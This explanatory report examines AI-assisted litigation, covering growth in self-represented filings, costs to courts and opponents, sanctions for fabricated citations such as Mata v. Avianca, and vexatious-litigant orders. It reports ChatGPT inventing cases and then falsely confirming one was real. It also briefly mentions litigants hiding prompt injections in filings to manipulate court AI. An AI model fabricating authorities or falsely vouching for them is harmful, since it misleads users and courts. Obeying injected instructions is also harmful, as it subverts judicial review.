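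A better test would have lawyers rate the merit of a random sample of complaints from before and after 2022, without knowing the filing dates or outcomes. Cohen-Sasson proposes a similar review of a subset of complaints. The raters would still see only what the plaintiff wrote, so they could miss a good claim in a poorly drafted complaint, but they could separate frivolous claims from ones that need better facts.

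Some benefits of suing do not depend on winning. Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value in itself, and that a person whose case a judge dismisses is in a different position from one who could never reach a court. This is a fair point, though the hearing may be brief, since nearly half of the AI-flagged cases ended before the defendant answered. More filings can also produce more successes, even if the odds stay the same. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The terms are unknown, and chatbots did not cause all of the increase, but hundreds more people each quarter are reaching some kind of agreement.

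### Pseudolegal claims

Neither study counts pseudolegal filings separately, and no other published count of them seems to cover the period since chatbots arrived. Federal case categories are based on a lawsuit's subject, not its legal theory, so a suit by a borrower who tried to pay his mortgage with a homemade note could be listed under foreclosure alongside legitimate disputes.

The available evidence is anecdotal. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that attorneys are finding fabricated citations and debunked arguments throughout recent self-represented lawsuits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. The debunked arguments could be pseudolaw, such as the theory that banks lend nothing of value, or ordinary defenses that courts have repeatedly rejected.

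Even a large increase in pseudolegal cases would not show up in overall outcomes. If they doubled from 1% to 2% of self-represented filings, and judges dismissed all of them and 60% of everything else, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Researchers could get a rough count by searching complaints for phrases such as "accepted for value" and for names written with extra colons, much as clerks in Alberta did when they screened documents by hand. This would miss pseudolegal arguments that a chatbot had rewritten in conventional legal language, so they would also have to read a sample of the complaints.

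## What extra filings cost courts and opponents

Courts and opponents have to deal with every added case, even if the added cases are only slightly weaker than earlier ones. A chatbot can cut the work of drafting a motion from days to minutes, but the opponent still has to read it, check its citations and answer it, and the court still has to read it, check it and rule on it.

### The work behind one meritless motion

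Suppose the warehouse worker's employer files an answer denying that it fired her because of her race. She believes the denial is a lie and asks a chatbot what to do about it. The chatbot drafts a 30-page motion, citing 25 cases, asking the judge to punish the employer's lawyers. The motion is hopeless because lawyers may deny an allegation that their client disputes, but several people still have to work on it.

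| Person | Work |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Enters the motion in the docket and makes sure it reaches the judge |
| Employer's lawyer | Reads it, looks up the cases, explains it to the client and writes a response |
| Judge's staff | Read the motion and the response, check the citations again and often draft an order |
| Judge | Decides the motion and signs the order |

If it takes ten minutes to find each decision and read the relevant part, checking 25 citations takes about four hours. The employer's lawyer and the court's staff may each spend that time.

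In an Oklahoma lawsuit, a school district's lawyers asked for $7,000 for reviewing and answering one motion, Bloomberg Law reports. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, had sued the district, saying it removed him illegally after he complained about the treatment of female athletes. He used AI to help write the motion, which accused the lawyers of filing false claims and cited fictitious cases. The lawyers had a reason to count their hours generously, and the judge fined Brownfield only $500. But even a quarter of the $7,000 would be far more than it cost to draft the motion with a chatbot.

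The effort of drafting used to limit how many motions people filed, since few could spend a weekend on each one for months. Lawyers interviewed for Harrison Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts* described litigants who now file as many as four motions a week. Complaints that might once have filled a page or two sometimes run to hundreds of pages, and one was nearly 600.

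### More cases, and more activity in each

Shah and Levy measured the load on federal courts by counting docket entries in the first 180 days of each case. In the spring of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court than before chatbots. The table separates the growth in cases from the growth in activity per case. The case counts are estimates based on the other two rows.

| Self-represented cases in an average court | Before chatbots | Spring 2025 | Ratio |
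|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per quarter | about 61 | about 114 | 1.87 |
| Docket entries per case | 16.9 | 23.3 | 1.38 |
| Total docket entries | about 1,030 | about 2,650 | 2.58 |

If the number of cases had grown but the average number of entries per case had not, the total would have been about 1,930. The other 720 or so entries came from the increase in entries per case.

The 158% figure describes a single quarter, the latest that Shah and Levy could observe in full. The average increase from late 2022 to mid-2025 was 64%, and most of the growth came in 2025. Docket entries are a rough measure of work because they include the opponent's responses and the judge's orders, and because a one-line notice counts as much as a 100-page motion. If filings have also become longer, the count understates the additional reading.

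Almost all of the increase in entries per case came from the "simple" categories, such as civil rights and employment, where entries rose from 16.4 to 24.3 per case. In the "complex" categories, they rose from 19.0 to 19.2. This is consistent with chatbots helping people write more motions, since in many complex cases a judge reviews an existing record, which may leave less to argue about.

But entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, though a change in how courts record their work could also have raised the count. If entries in self-represented cases had grown only at the same rate as in represented ones, they would have reached about 20.9, so only 2.4 of the 6.4 additional entries are beyond that shared growth.

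Lawyers also handle far more cases. Four more entries in each of roughly 200,000 represented cases a year would add about 800,000 entries nationwide, compared with fewer than 600,000 from self-represented cases. This is a rough estimate that applies figures from 54 districts to the whole country. Courts probably take longer to deal with an entry in a self-represented case, because no lawyer has removed the irrelevant parts. Even so, self-represented litigants are not responsible for all of the courts' additional paperwork.

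### Why cases are not taking longer

The share of self-represented cases ending within 180 days has barely changed, despite so much more activity. Shah and Levy found the same at 90 and 365 days, and in cases with lawyers.

Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. He handled the AI-assisted lawsuit by Donald Sauve, the man trying to regain his home. The court had to read, catalog and docket each of Sauve's 50 additional filings before Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

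In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings, as Mach (2026) reported in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*. Three Florida appeal judges criticized a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments", in a warning that Wilkins (2026) described in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*.

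Courts may have had some slack, which would explain why case durations stayed stable despite the judges' alarm. An average court received about 1,620 more entries per quarter from self-represented cases. If each takes the court 20 minutes, they add 540 hours, roughly one full-time employee's work for the quarter. If each takes two hours, they add 3,240 hours, or about six employees' work. Courts could plausibly absorb 540 hours without delay, but absorbing 3,240 would be much harder.

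Judges and their staff may also be spending less time on each filing. This would keep cases moving but could lead to more mistakes. These mistakes would not show up in outcome statistics, because a wrongly dismissed case is recorded like any other dismissal.

Some court officials may be working longer hours. Sophia Ficarrotta, a Washington State lawyer who represents victims of domestic violence, told Harrison Dupré about a court commissioner who spent a night going through 500 pages of irrelevant AI-generated pleadings before a hearing. Salaried officials can do a lot of extra work before cases start to take longer.

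Faster drafting could also hide some of the strain on courts. A litigant who answers a motion the same day leaves the judge more time to rule before the case reaches 180 days. Shah and Levy plan to test whether shorter gaps between filings have offset the increase in their number.

Delays may also still appear. The number of entries rose most in 2025, but the one-year measure includes no cases filed that year, and the 180-day measure includes only those filed in the first half of 2025. Neither would show a backlog that built up later. In early 2025 the federal courts were busier but still keeping up, so Schiltz's warning is better understood as a forecast.

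### What opponents pay

Opponents bear the most extreme costs. In early 2025, a married couple in Florida were a few hundred dollars behind on their homeowners' association fees. They sued the association without a lawyer, arguing that a state law barred it from collecting them. Within weeks, they were accusing the association and its lawyers of a racketeering conspiracy in AI-drafted filings.

A lawyer involved in the case told Harrison Dupré that the couple were soon submitting "five, ten, 12 different filings" a day. The couple made much the same demands in each, including an immediate judgment and the disbarment of all the lawyers. They also filed complaints with the state bar and claimed to have alerted the FBI. When a law firm asked them to give the court their AI prompts, they refused, saying they were building a "proprietary" AI system for Florida law that they planned to turn into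 a business.

The court eventually dismissed the claims and barred the couple from bringing them again. The couple had paid about as much to file the lawsuit as they originally owed. This is only one side's account, from a lawyer who stayed anonymous to avoid provoking them.

Two other lawyers told Harrison Dupré that AI-generated motions had raised their clients' bills. One dispute that would once have cost about $2,000 cost more than $20,000, and another that should have cost about $5,000 cost more than $70,000. The insurer Nippon Life claims it spent $300,000 on the case that led to its lawsuit against OpenAI.

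Ordinary cases seem to cost only a little more. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, a partner at the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, estimated that defending against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10% to 15% more than defending against a typical employment claim. She attributes this to larger settlement demands, more motions and longer fights over discovery. Her estimate is compatible with the extreme bills, because most defendants could pay little or no more than before while a few face ruinous costs. If 99 cases cost the same as before and one costs 12 times as much, the average rises by 11%.

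Costs rise partly because a chatbot user has little reason to stop filing. A lawyer working for a share of the award, by contrast, picks motions likely to help, since each one takes unpaid time. Minh Vu, a partner at Seyfarth Shaw who defends businesses against disability claims, said self-represented opponents sometimes answered her team's filings within an hour. Courts can order litigants to repay some of their opponents' costs. In one case, lawyers for internet domain companies asked for more than $210,000 and got about $66,000, Strom reports.

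Higher defense costs also make weak claims more valuable. A company that expects to win a case but would spend $5,000 defending it might save money by settling for $3,000. If repeated motions raise the cost of defense to $20,000, even a $15,000 settlement would save money. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises companies to keep fighting meritless cases because a reputation for settling can cost more in the long run. Its article *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* also warns that baseless cases may now last longer, though the federal data through early 2025 show no general increase in duration. Law firms like this one earn money from defending such cases, but a company that faces many similar claims does have reason to worry that settling will attract more.

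The opponents who pay for these filings include individuals and local governments. Ficarrotta said AI had tripled the paperwork she has to read, and she has to bill her clients for that time. An abusive former partner could exploit this by filing motions for free that each cost his victim hundreds of dollars. A lawyer for a local government on the West Coast said his office was struggling to keep up with AI-generated lawsuits and letters from residents, and taxpayers pay for that work.

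Shah and Levy worry that federal agencies will face the same problem, because agencies cannot quickly hire more lawyers when the number of suits grows. The immigration cases in Vermont are a good example. Appeals over government benefits are a weaker example, because *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell.

Some of these costs are a normal result of letting more people use the courts. An employer that fired someone illegally should be held responsible, even if the worker needed a chatbot to sue. The clearest waste comes from repetitive motions, fabricated legal authorities and claims that no lawyer could make viable.

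### Other litigants

When a judge spends an evening on irrelevant filings, other people may wait longer for a hearing. Ficarrotta noted that many others were waiting to be heard on the same day as the case with 500 pages of AI-generated pleadings. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said that AI may give more people access to the courts but also make waits longer. The federal data do not show such a delay for represented cases, but they do not cover the state courts where people seek protection orders, custody and relief from eviction. A delay of a few weeks can matter much more to someone in danger at home than to two companies in a contract dispute.

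Self-represented people with good claims could also suffer if judges come to distrust anything that looks AI-written. 404 Media found that 804 of the 1,353 cases then in Damien Charlotin's database of AI fabrications involved self-represented litigants, so judges have good reason to check their citations. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who represents workers, told Bloomberg Law that frivolous claims and false citations hurt efforts to protect workers' rights.

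AI style is a poor guide to whether a claim has merit. *The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed AI-flagged complaints somewhat more often than others, but the difference was far too small to assume that any particular complaint is hopeless. Brownfield's case shows why a bad filing shouldn't be taken as proof of a bad claim. After he was fined, he was still preparing for trial, a stage that very few self-represented plaintiffs reach.

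This kind of distrust is hard to measure because a judge who reads a document less charitably is unlikely to say so in the ruling. Some judges may react the opposite way. Maritza Braswell, the Colorado magistrate judge who finds AI-assisted motions easier to understand, told Kim that she can probably help a litigant more when she understands the argument better.

### Using AI to read the filings

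Chatbots might reduce the work of reading filings as well as writing them. Levy suggested to 404 Media that judges could use AI for routine work while making the decisions themselves. Braswell already uses AI to vet court documents.

AI is already good at some legal research tasks. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a legal research system, built at Stanford's RegLab, that repeated a survey from Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in a 2010 Supreme Court case. Breyer had listed federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. His list filled 43 pages and probably took his staff days to compile. The system found 93% of those officials in under an hour, along with at least eight he had missed.

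They also asked Claude Fable 5 to examine objections to a change in federal environmental rules. In 18 minutes, it searched a collection of 88,800 public comments, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with references. But it looked at only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed important objections, and a judge who saw only the polished memo would not have known this.

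Ho and Martin, who work at Stanford, favor giving courts more access to AI but also report its failures. They asked a model to argue a real case, and when a question misdescribed an earlier ruling, the model accepted the description and reasoned from it. This weakness matters for reading meritless filings, which often rest on a false premise. An AI summary of a pseudolegal brief could make the theory clearer without mentioning that courts have always rejected it.

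The most promising uses are probably narrower, such as checking whether a cited case exists, or comparing a new motion with earlier ones and highlighting what has changed. In the domain-name dispute, the plaintiff's opening brief on appeal ran to 456 pages, most of them copies of motions he had already filed. A program could identify the copied pages in seconds. Judging whether a real case supports an argument is harder. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a high false-alarm rate when it checked legal briefs, which would create more work for staff.

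Mistakes by a court are more serious than mistakes by a litigant. Two federal judges have acknowledged that people in their chambers used AI to draft orders containing fabricated material, according to Ho and Martin. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants. Courts that use AI therefore have to check its work, which uses up some of the time the AI saves.

In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool for work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. About a fifth prohibited AI in their chambers. The judges also said training lagged behind use, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Wider use could therefore save courts time, although the tests by Ho and Martin involved legal research rather than large numbers of repetitive motions.

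Opponents can use AI to draft responses as well as to read filings. If AI halved the work of answering Brownfield's motion, the district's estimated cost would fall from $7,000 to $3,500. But cheaper responses could also lead lawyers to file more, which would give judges even more to read. The growing number of docket entries in cases with lawyers on both sides suggests that they may already be doing so.

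## Sanctions for fabricated citations and frivolous AI drafts

Sanctions can shift some of the burden of a careless AI draft to the person who filed it. So far, judges have used them mainly against fabricated citations, which are easy to prove. Hopeless arguments that cite real cases are harder to punish.

### What a signature certifies

In the US federal courts, the main basis for sanctions is Rule 11. A lawyer has to sign every filing, and a litigant without a lawyer has to sign it herself. Under the rule's text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, anyone who signs or files a document, or later argues for it, certifies four things after a reasonable inquiry:

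- She has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports her legal arguments, or she has a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
- Evidence supports her factual claims, or probably will after further investigation.
- She has a reasonable basis for denying the other side's factual claims.

Suppose the warehouse worker files a motion with 25 citations, three of them invented. She has probably broken the second promise, because an invented decision is not existing law. The employer's lawyer can prepare a motion for sanctions, but he must send it to her and wait 21 days before filing it. If she withdraws or corrects her motion in that time, he cannot file his.

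The judge can also act alone by issuing an "order to show cause", which requires the filer to explain why she has not broken the rule. The filer then has no 21-day grace period.

A Rule 11 sanction may be no harsher than needed to deter the worker and others in her position. The judge can give her an instruction or impose a fine payable to the court. The judge can also order her to pay the employer's legal fees, but under this rule only if the employer asked for sanctions. A client with a lawyer cannot be fined for the lawyer's bad legal arguments, but the worker can be fined for hers because she signed the motion herself.

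Judges also have an inherent power to control their own proceedings, which allows them to award legal fees against someone who willfully disobeys an order or acts in bad faith (New York City Bar, 2023). If the offender is a lawyer, the judge can alert the state bar, which can suspend the lawyer's license. This sanction isn't available against self-represented litigants because they have no license.

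### How *Mata v. Avianca* unfolded

The first well-known sanctions for AI-invented cases came in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed a two-year deadline in an air travel treaty. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

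In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what the lawyers did. Steven Schwartz, who had practiced only in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the deadline had paused, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to the federal court, checked the brief's flow and grammar and signed it without reading any of the cases.

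The lawyers then had several chances to correct the mistake:

- **March 15:** Avianca told the court that it could not find most of the cases. Neither lawyer withdrew the brief.
- **April 11 and 12:** Castel, who could not find them either, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation.
- **April 25:** LoDuca submitted excerpts of the supposed decisions, including six that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a wrongful death suit and turned into a complaint by a man whom an airline had refused to let board.
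- **May 4:** Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.
- **May 25:** Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether *Varghese* was real, and it had told him yes.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He did not order an apology, reasoning that a compelled one would not be sincere. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so he did not award them.

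The sanction required a finding of bad faith, because careless research alone is not enough under Rule 11 when a judge in New York's federal courts starts the process. Judge Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed in March or April, so the penalty was largely for what they did after the mistake.

Eight days before the more famous *Mata* ruling, a Maine court awarded legal fees and costs and dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint that cited two fabricated cases, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The Maine litigant seems to have been penalized more heavily than Mata's lawyers, but the case received far less publicity and so did less to warn others.

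### Wasted costs and contempt in England

Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, explained what English judges can do about fabricated citations. Frederick Ayinde wanted his council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real ruling about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law requires councils to house people during such a review, but it only allows them to.

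The council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. Ayinde's law center, a small charity, sent a reply drafted by the barrister that dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors". Ayinde's claim still achieved its purpose, because the council had given him somewhere to live by the time a judge considered the citations.

The judge made a "wasted costs" order, which requires lawyers to personally pay costs they have caused. To do so, he had to find that they had acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this had led to unnecessary costs, and that the order would be just. The barrister and the law center each had to pay the council £2,000. He also required a referral to their regulators.

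The barrister denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. The first judge could not tell where the cases had come from, but he did not need to, because she had put them in the document without caring whether they existed.

Contempt of court is more serious and can bring up to two years in prison. It requires proof, to the criminal standard, that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. NLJ's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that Sharp and a second judge decided against contempt proceedings for the barrister and for a lawyer in another case. But Sharp warned lawyers that public criticism alone would rarely be enough in future.

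Wasted costs orders and regulatory sanctions apply only to professionals. If a litigant in person cites invented cases, an English judge can strike out the claim or make an ordinary costs order, but can hold the litigant in contempt only for deliberate deception.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin's database is the main source on how often AI fabrications appear in court filings. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It includes false quotations and misdescribed rulings as well as fabricated cases.

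| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 690 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Cases were accelerating then, but the number of new cases may now be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

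Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,644 after mid-December 2025. If the quarters are based on decision dates, about 250 of the added entries were older decisions that he found late. He has had the least time to find decisions from the latest quarters. Still, AI drafting spread quickly in 2026, so even a flat count would mean a smaller share of AI-written filings was getting people into trouble.

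Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than an earlier model, so improvement has not been steady. More people may also be checking their citations, and some judges may have stopped writing about fake ones.

Of the 2,184 entries in October, 1,492 were American. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database and counted 885 American entries for self-represented litigants (59%) and 587 for lawyers (39%). Self-represented people took part in only about 17% of federal civil cases in 2025, so they appear to be heavily overrepresented, though the comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts.

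The pattern is similar in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents. In February 2025 he knew of only two or three incidents.

### From a warning to a suspended license

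Most entries do not involve a fine. In a late-May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 30 of the 50 most recent decisions concerned self-represented litigants. Fourteen of the 30 received a warning or admonishment, and eight had no recorded penalty. Three had to pay, and the largest amount was $1,000. In the other five cases, the court took other measures, such as striking part of a brief or requiring a certification with every future filing.

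Lawyers faced more serious consequences. Of the 20 entries involving lawyers, five included a referral to a regulator or a public reprimand. In another five, the lawyer had been ordered to explain and the outcome was not yet known. A federal court barred one Alabama lawyer, who had used false quotations, from appearing before it for six months.

Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the American entries for lawyers, about 27%. The median was $3,000, though this mixes fines with awards of legal fees. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which lawyers had deleted fake cases from a brief but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The judge called this a coverup. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay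 up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

As in *Mata*, dishonesty tends to make the penalty worse. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve. A federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that her penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

### The lawyers in the database

Most of the lawyers who submit these filings work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible for the filings, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%.

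These figures do not show that small firms make more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm produces. But Pfefferkorn's suggested explanation is plausible. A lawyer with too many cases and no assistant has more reason to trust a chatbot and less time to check its output. Schwartz's trouble getting access to federal cases and the overstretched charity in *Ayinde* both fit this explanation.

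A better research product would not fully solve the problem. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved paid tools from Westlaw. In the October 2026 data, 117 entries for American lawyers named a tool, and about 30 to 40 of those entries named one sold to lawyers.

### Cases the database misses

An entry requires someone to notice the fake citation and a judge to write about it. If the opponent has no lawyer, perhaps nobody checks. If the case settles first, the judge may never read the brief closely. Even a judge who finds the fake may ignore it and rule on the rest.

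The database could be missing many cases. If one in twenty of the 41,490 self-represented federal cases from fiscal 2025 contained a fabricated citation, there would be about 2,070 such cases in one court system in one year. The database had only 885 entries for self-represented Americans across all courts and years.

It also leaves out meritless filings that cite real law, so its count could fall while the number of hopeless filings continues to grow.

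### What self-represented litigants have paid

The amounts for self-represented litigants range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands.

| Case | What the litigant filed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Jarrus* (Michigan) | Three real cases, misdescribed | $300 from each of two plaintiffs |
| Brownfield (Oklahoma) | A motion citing fictitious cases | $500, when opponents sought $7,000 |
| *Lothamer* (Michigan) | 29 false citations, after a warning | $2,900 |
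| *Kruse v. Karlen* (Missouri) | An appeal brief in which 22 of 24 cited cases were fake | $10,000 |
| Domain-name dispute (California) | Motions that he later copied into a 456-page appeal brief | About $66,000, when opponents sought over $210,000 |

The amounts differ so much partly because they serve different purposes. The Michigan judges asked how large a fine would prevent a repeat. The Missouri and California payments went toward opponents' legal fees, which can grow with every motion. In the two cases where the opponents' request is known, the litigant paid much less than requested, so the opponents bore most of the cost.

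Paul Kimmel, the defendant in *Lothamer*, had already received a warning when he filed a brief with dozens of misrepresented or fake cases. He denied using AI and blamed editing errors and secondary sources. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* shows that Chief Judge Hala Jarbou did not need to decide whether he was telling the truth, because inventing the citations himself would have been worse. She fined him $100 for each false citation and said she would double the rate each time she had to deal with the problem again.

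Jarbou sanctioned Kimmel for failing to make a reasonable inquiry, without the finding of bad faith that Castel needed in New York. Her approach is easier to apply to people who sincerely trust a chatbot. It also exposes them to fines for honest carelessness, though she said occasional accidental misquotes would not justify a fine.

In *Jarrus*, Judge F. Kay Behm extended the same principle to real cases that a chatbot misdescribes. Michael Jarrus and his mother had filed an objection to a magistrate judge's warning about AI, and the objection still contained the words "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". Behm thought the existence of the cases was no defense. A judge who recognizes a case name may assume that the description is accurate, which makes the error harder to catch than an invented case.

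### Hopeless arguments with real citations

Under Rule 11, a judge can sanction someone for a frivolous argument only if existing law rules it out and there is no reasonable case for changing the law. Being unlikely to succeed does not make an argument frivolous. The judge must also explain the basis for any sanction in the order, so sanctioning a bad motion can take longer than denying it.

The rule's 21-day grace period also works better for an occasional bad motion than for a continuous stream. Someone who files four motions a week could file 12 more before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions over the first. The opponent then has to pay a lawyer to argue about sanctions and to answer the motions.

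In September 2026, Florida appeal judges criticized a family lawyer's scattershot arguments. They called her motion "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely" and said that they might refer her to the state bar, Wilkins reports. She denies using AI for any court filing. Her denial does not answer the main criticism, since a motion can be frivolous whether or not AI wrote it. But it shows the risk of treating the judges' phrase "AI slop" as a finding that a lawyer used AI when the only evidence is the writing.

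Courts can also punish attempts to manipulate AI systems that read filings. A Brazilian labor court has fined lawyers for this, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

### Do sanctions deter anyone?

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by October 2026, even though lawyers should be the easiest people to deter, since they file often, read legal news and have careers to protect. *Mata* did not stop the practice, but it may have slowed it, because far more lawyers were using AI by 2026 and nobody knows how many would have filed unchecked drafts without the publicity.

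Self-represented litigants are less likely to have heard of these cases, and most AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's data came from first-time filers. A fine against Kimmel does not warn someone in another state who has never been to court. The Arizona widow who paid a business for her court papers did not know they contained fake citations. A plain warning when someone opens a case would reach more of these people than a published fine.

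Even a litigant who knows the risk may find that checking citations isn't worth the time. Suppose a draft has 25 citations, two of them fake, and checking them takes four hours. If the litigant values that time at $15 an hour, it is worth $60. At Jarbou's rate of $100 per false citation, the fine would be $200, so checking saves money only if the chance of having to pay is above 30%. Courts had caught all 30 self-represented litigants in the May sample, but only 10% had to pay anything. The risk of losing the motion or the judge's trust is probably a stronger reason to check than the fine.

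Fines are least effective against people who cannot pay them. Jarrus and his mother had fee waivers, and Behm acknowledged that a fine might be ineffective. She asked what they spent on AI and concluded that Jarrus could afford a sanction because he paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, roughly $240 a year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions*. A subscription is weak evidence of ability to pay, since someone may buy one precisely because he cannot afford a lawyer, and this test cannot be applied to people who use a free version. Behm also warned that nonpayment could lead to dismissal, so a litigant without $300 could lose a case that a wealthier one could keep by paying.

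Warnings do not always work either. Kimmel and Jarrus ignored one, and Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. But people who stop after a warning rarely appear in a second order, so these examples make warnings look less effective than they are. A fair test would compare the later filings of everyone who was warned with those of people who were fined for a similar mistake.

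### The case for leniency

Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". A lawyer can usually open a legal database and read the case. A self-represented litigant may not know that free databases exist, or that a chatbot can invent a decision and then falsely confirm that it exists. Schwartz, who had practiced law for about 30 years, said he had not thought this was possible. It seems harsh to expect a tenant or a fired warehouse worker to know better.

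Large penalties could also discourage people with good claims. An employee who hears that someone had to pay $10,000 over a brief may decide not to sue, even if her evidence is strong. A judge can often deal with a first mistake by ignoring the citation and allowing a corrected filing. In May 2026, a Delaware court gave a self-represented litigant a warning and permission to refile.

The main objection to leniency is that the opponent must still pay the legal costs, whether or not the litigant meant harm. Kimmel's excuses also show that some people will claim to be confused for as long as it works.

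A warning for the first mistake and rising fines after that would answer most of this objection. Courts could still make litigants who can pay reimburse an opponent for the work of checking fake citations, but not for the whole lawsuit. Many judges already seem to follow roughly this approach. It does little to stop people who accept each fine, or cannot pay it, and keep filing. Some courts restrict such people's filings. In May 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a self-represented litigant from filing anything further without a lawyer.

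## Persistent litigants and the orders that restrict them

Some people keep filing despite warnings and fines. A court can then require them to get permission before they file anything more. American judges do this through a pre-filing order. Courts have had such powers for more than a century, but for most of that time they used them against very few people.

### A law for three or four people

The UK Parliament changed the law in 1896 mainly because one man, Alexander Chaffers, sued so often, according to *Alexander Chaffers and the Genesis of the Vexatious Actions Act 1896* (Taggart, 2004). The Act allowed the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, to ask the High Court for an order against anyone who had "habitually and persistently" brought vexatious cases without reasonable grounds. The court had to give that person a chance to respond. Anyone under an order could start a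 case only if a High Court judge agreed that it was not an abuse of the court process and had some apparent basis.

Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, shows that the bill had critics. J. F. Oswald, the member for Oldham, argued that courts should be open to everyone, that judges could already throw out frivolous cases, and that Parliament was abandoning a principle because one man had made himself "somewhat obnoxious". He lost by 144 votes to 41. When another member asked why the bill left out Ireland, the Attorney General replied that no need had arisen there, while England had seen "three or four cases" in ten years. T. M. Healy complained that nobody had thought of acting until "great people" became the targets.

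These orders stayed rare. The Australian state of Victoria made its first in 1930 and had declared only 14 people vexatious by the end of 2007.

### The people who do not stop

Psychiatrists took an interest in such people even earlier. In 1857, the German doctor Casper described a "claimant's delusion", in which someone starts with one case against one enemy, then sues more and more people and accuses every judge who rules against him of bias. *From Querulous to Suicidal* traces the later history of the idea. The diagnosis fell out of favor in the late twentieth century, partly because critics thought it treated people as ill for pursuing their rights.

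In the best-known modern study, *Unusually persistent complainants* (2004), Lester, Wilson and colleagues asked experienced staff at six Australian ombudsman offices to fill in questionnaires about closed cases. These offices handle complaints that other bodies have failed to resolve. The staff chose 52 people they considered unusually persistent. For comparison, they took the next closed case on the register with a similar complaint from someone of the same sex and roughly the same age. These comparison cases produced 44 usable questionnaires.

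| | Persistent group | Comparison group |
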